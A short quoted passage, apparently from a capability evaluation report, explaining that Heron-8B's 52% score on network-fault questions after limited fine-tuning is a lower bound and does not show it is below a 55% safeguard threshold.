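> With 1,000 training questions and less than 100 GPU-hours, Heron-8B answered 52% of new questions about network faults correctly (95% interval 46% to 58%). This score estimates the least that a team with this budget could achieve. It does not show that the model is below the 55% threshold, because the experiment did not include RL, outside tools or repeated attempts, any of which might raise the score. The developer should apply the extra safeguards until a larger test or a stronger method shows whether the model is below the threshold.
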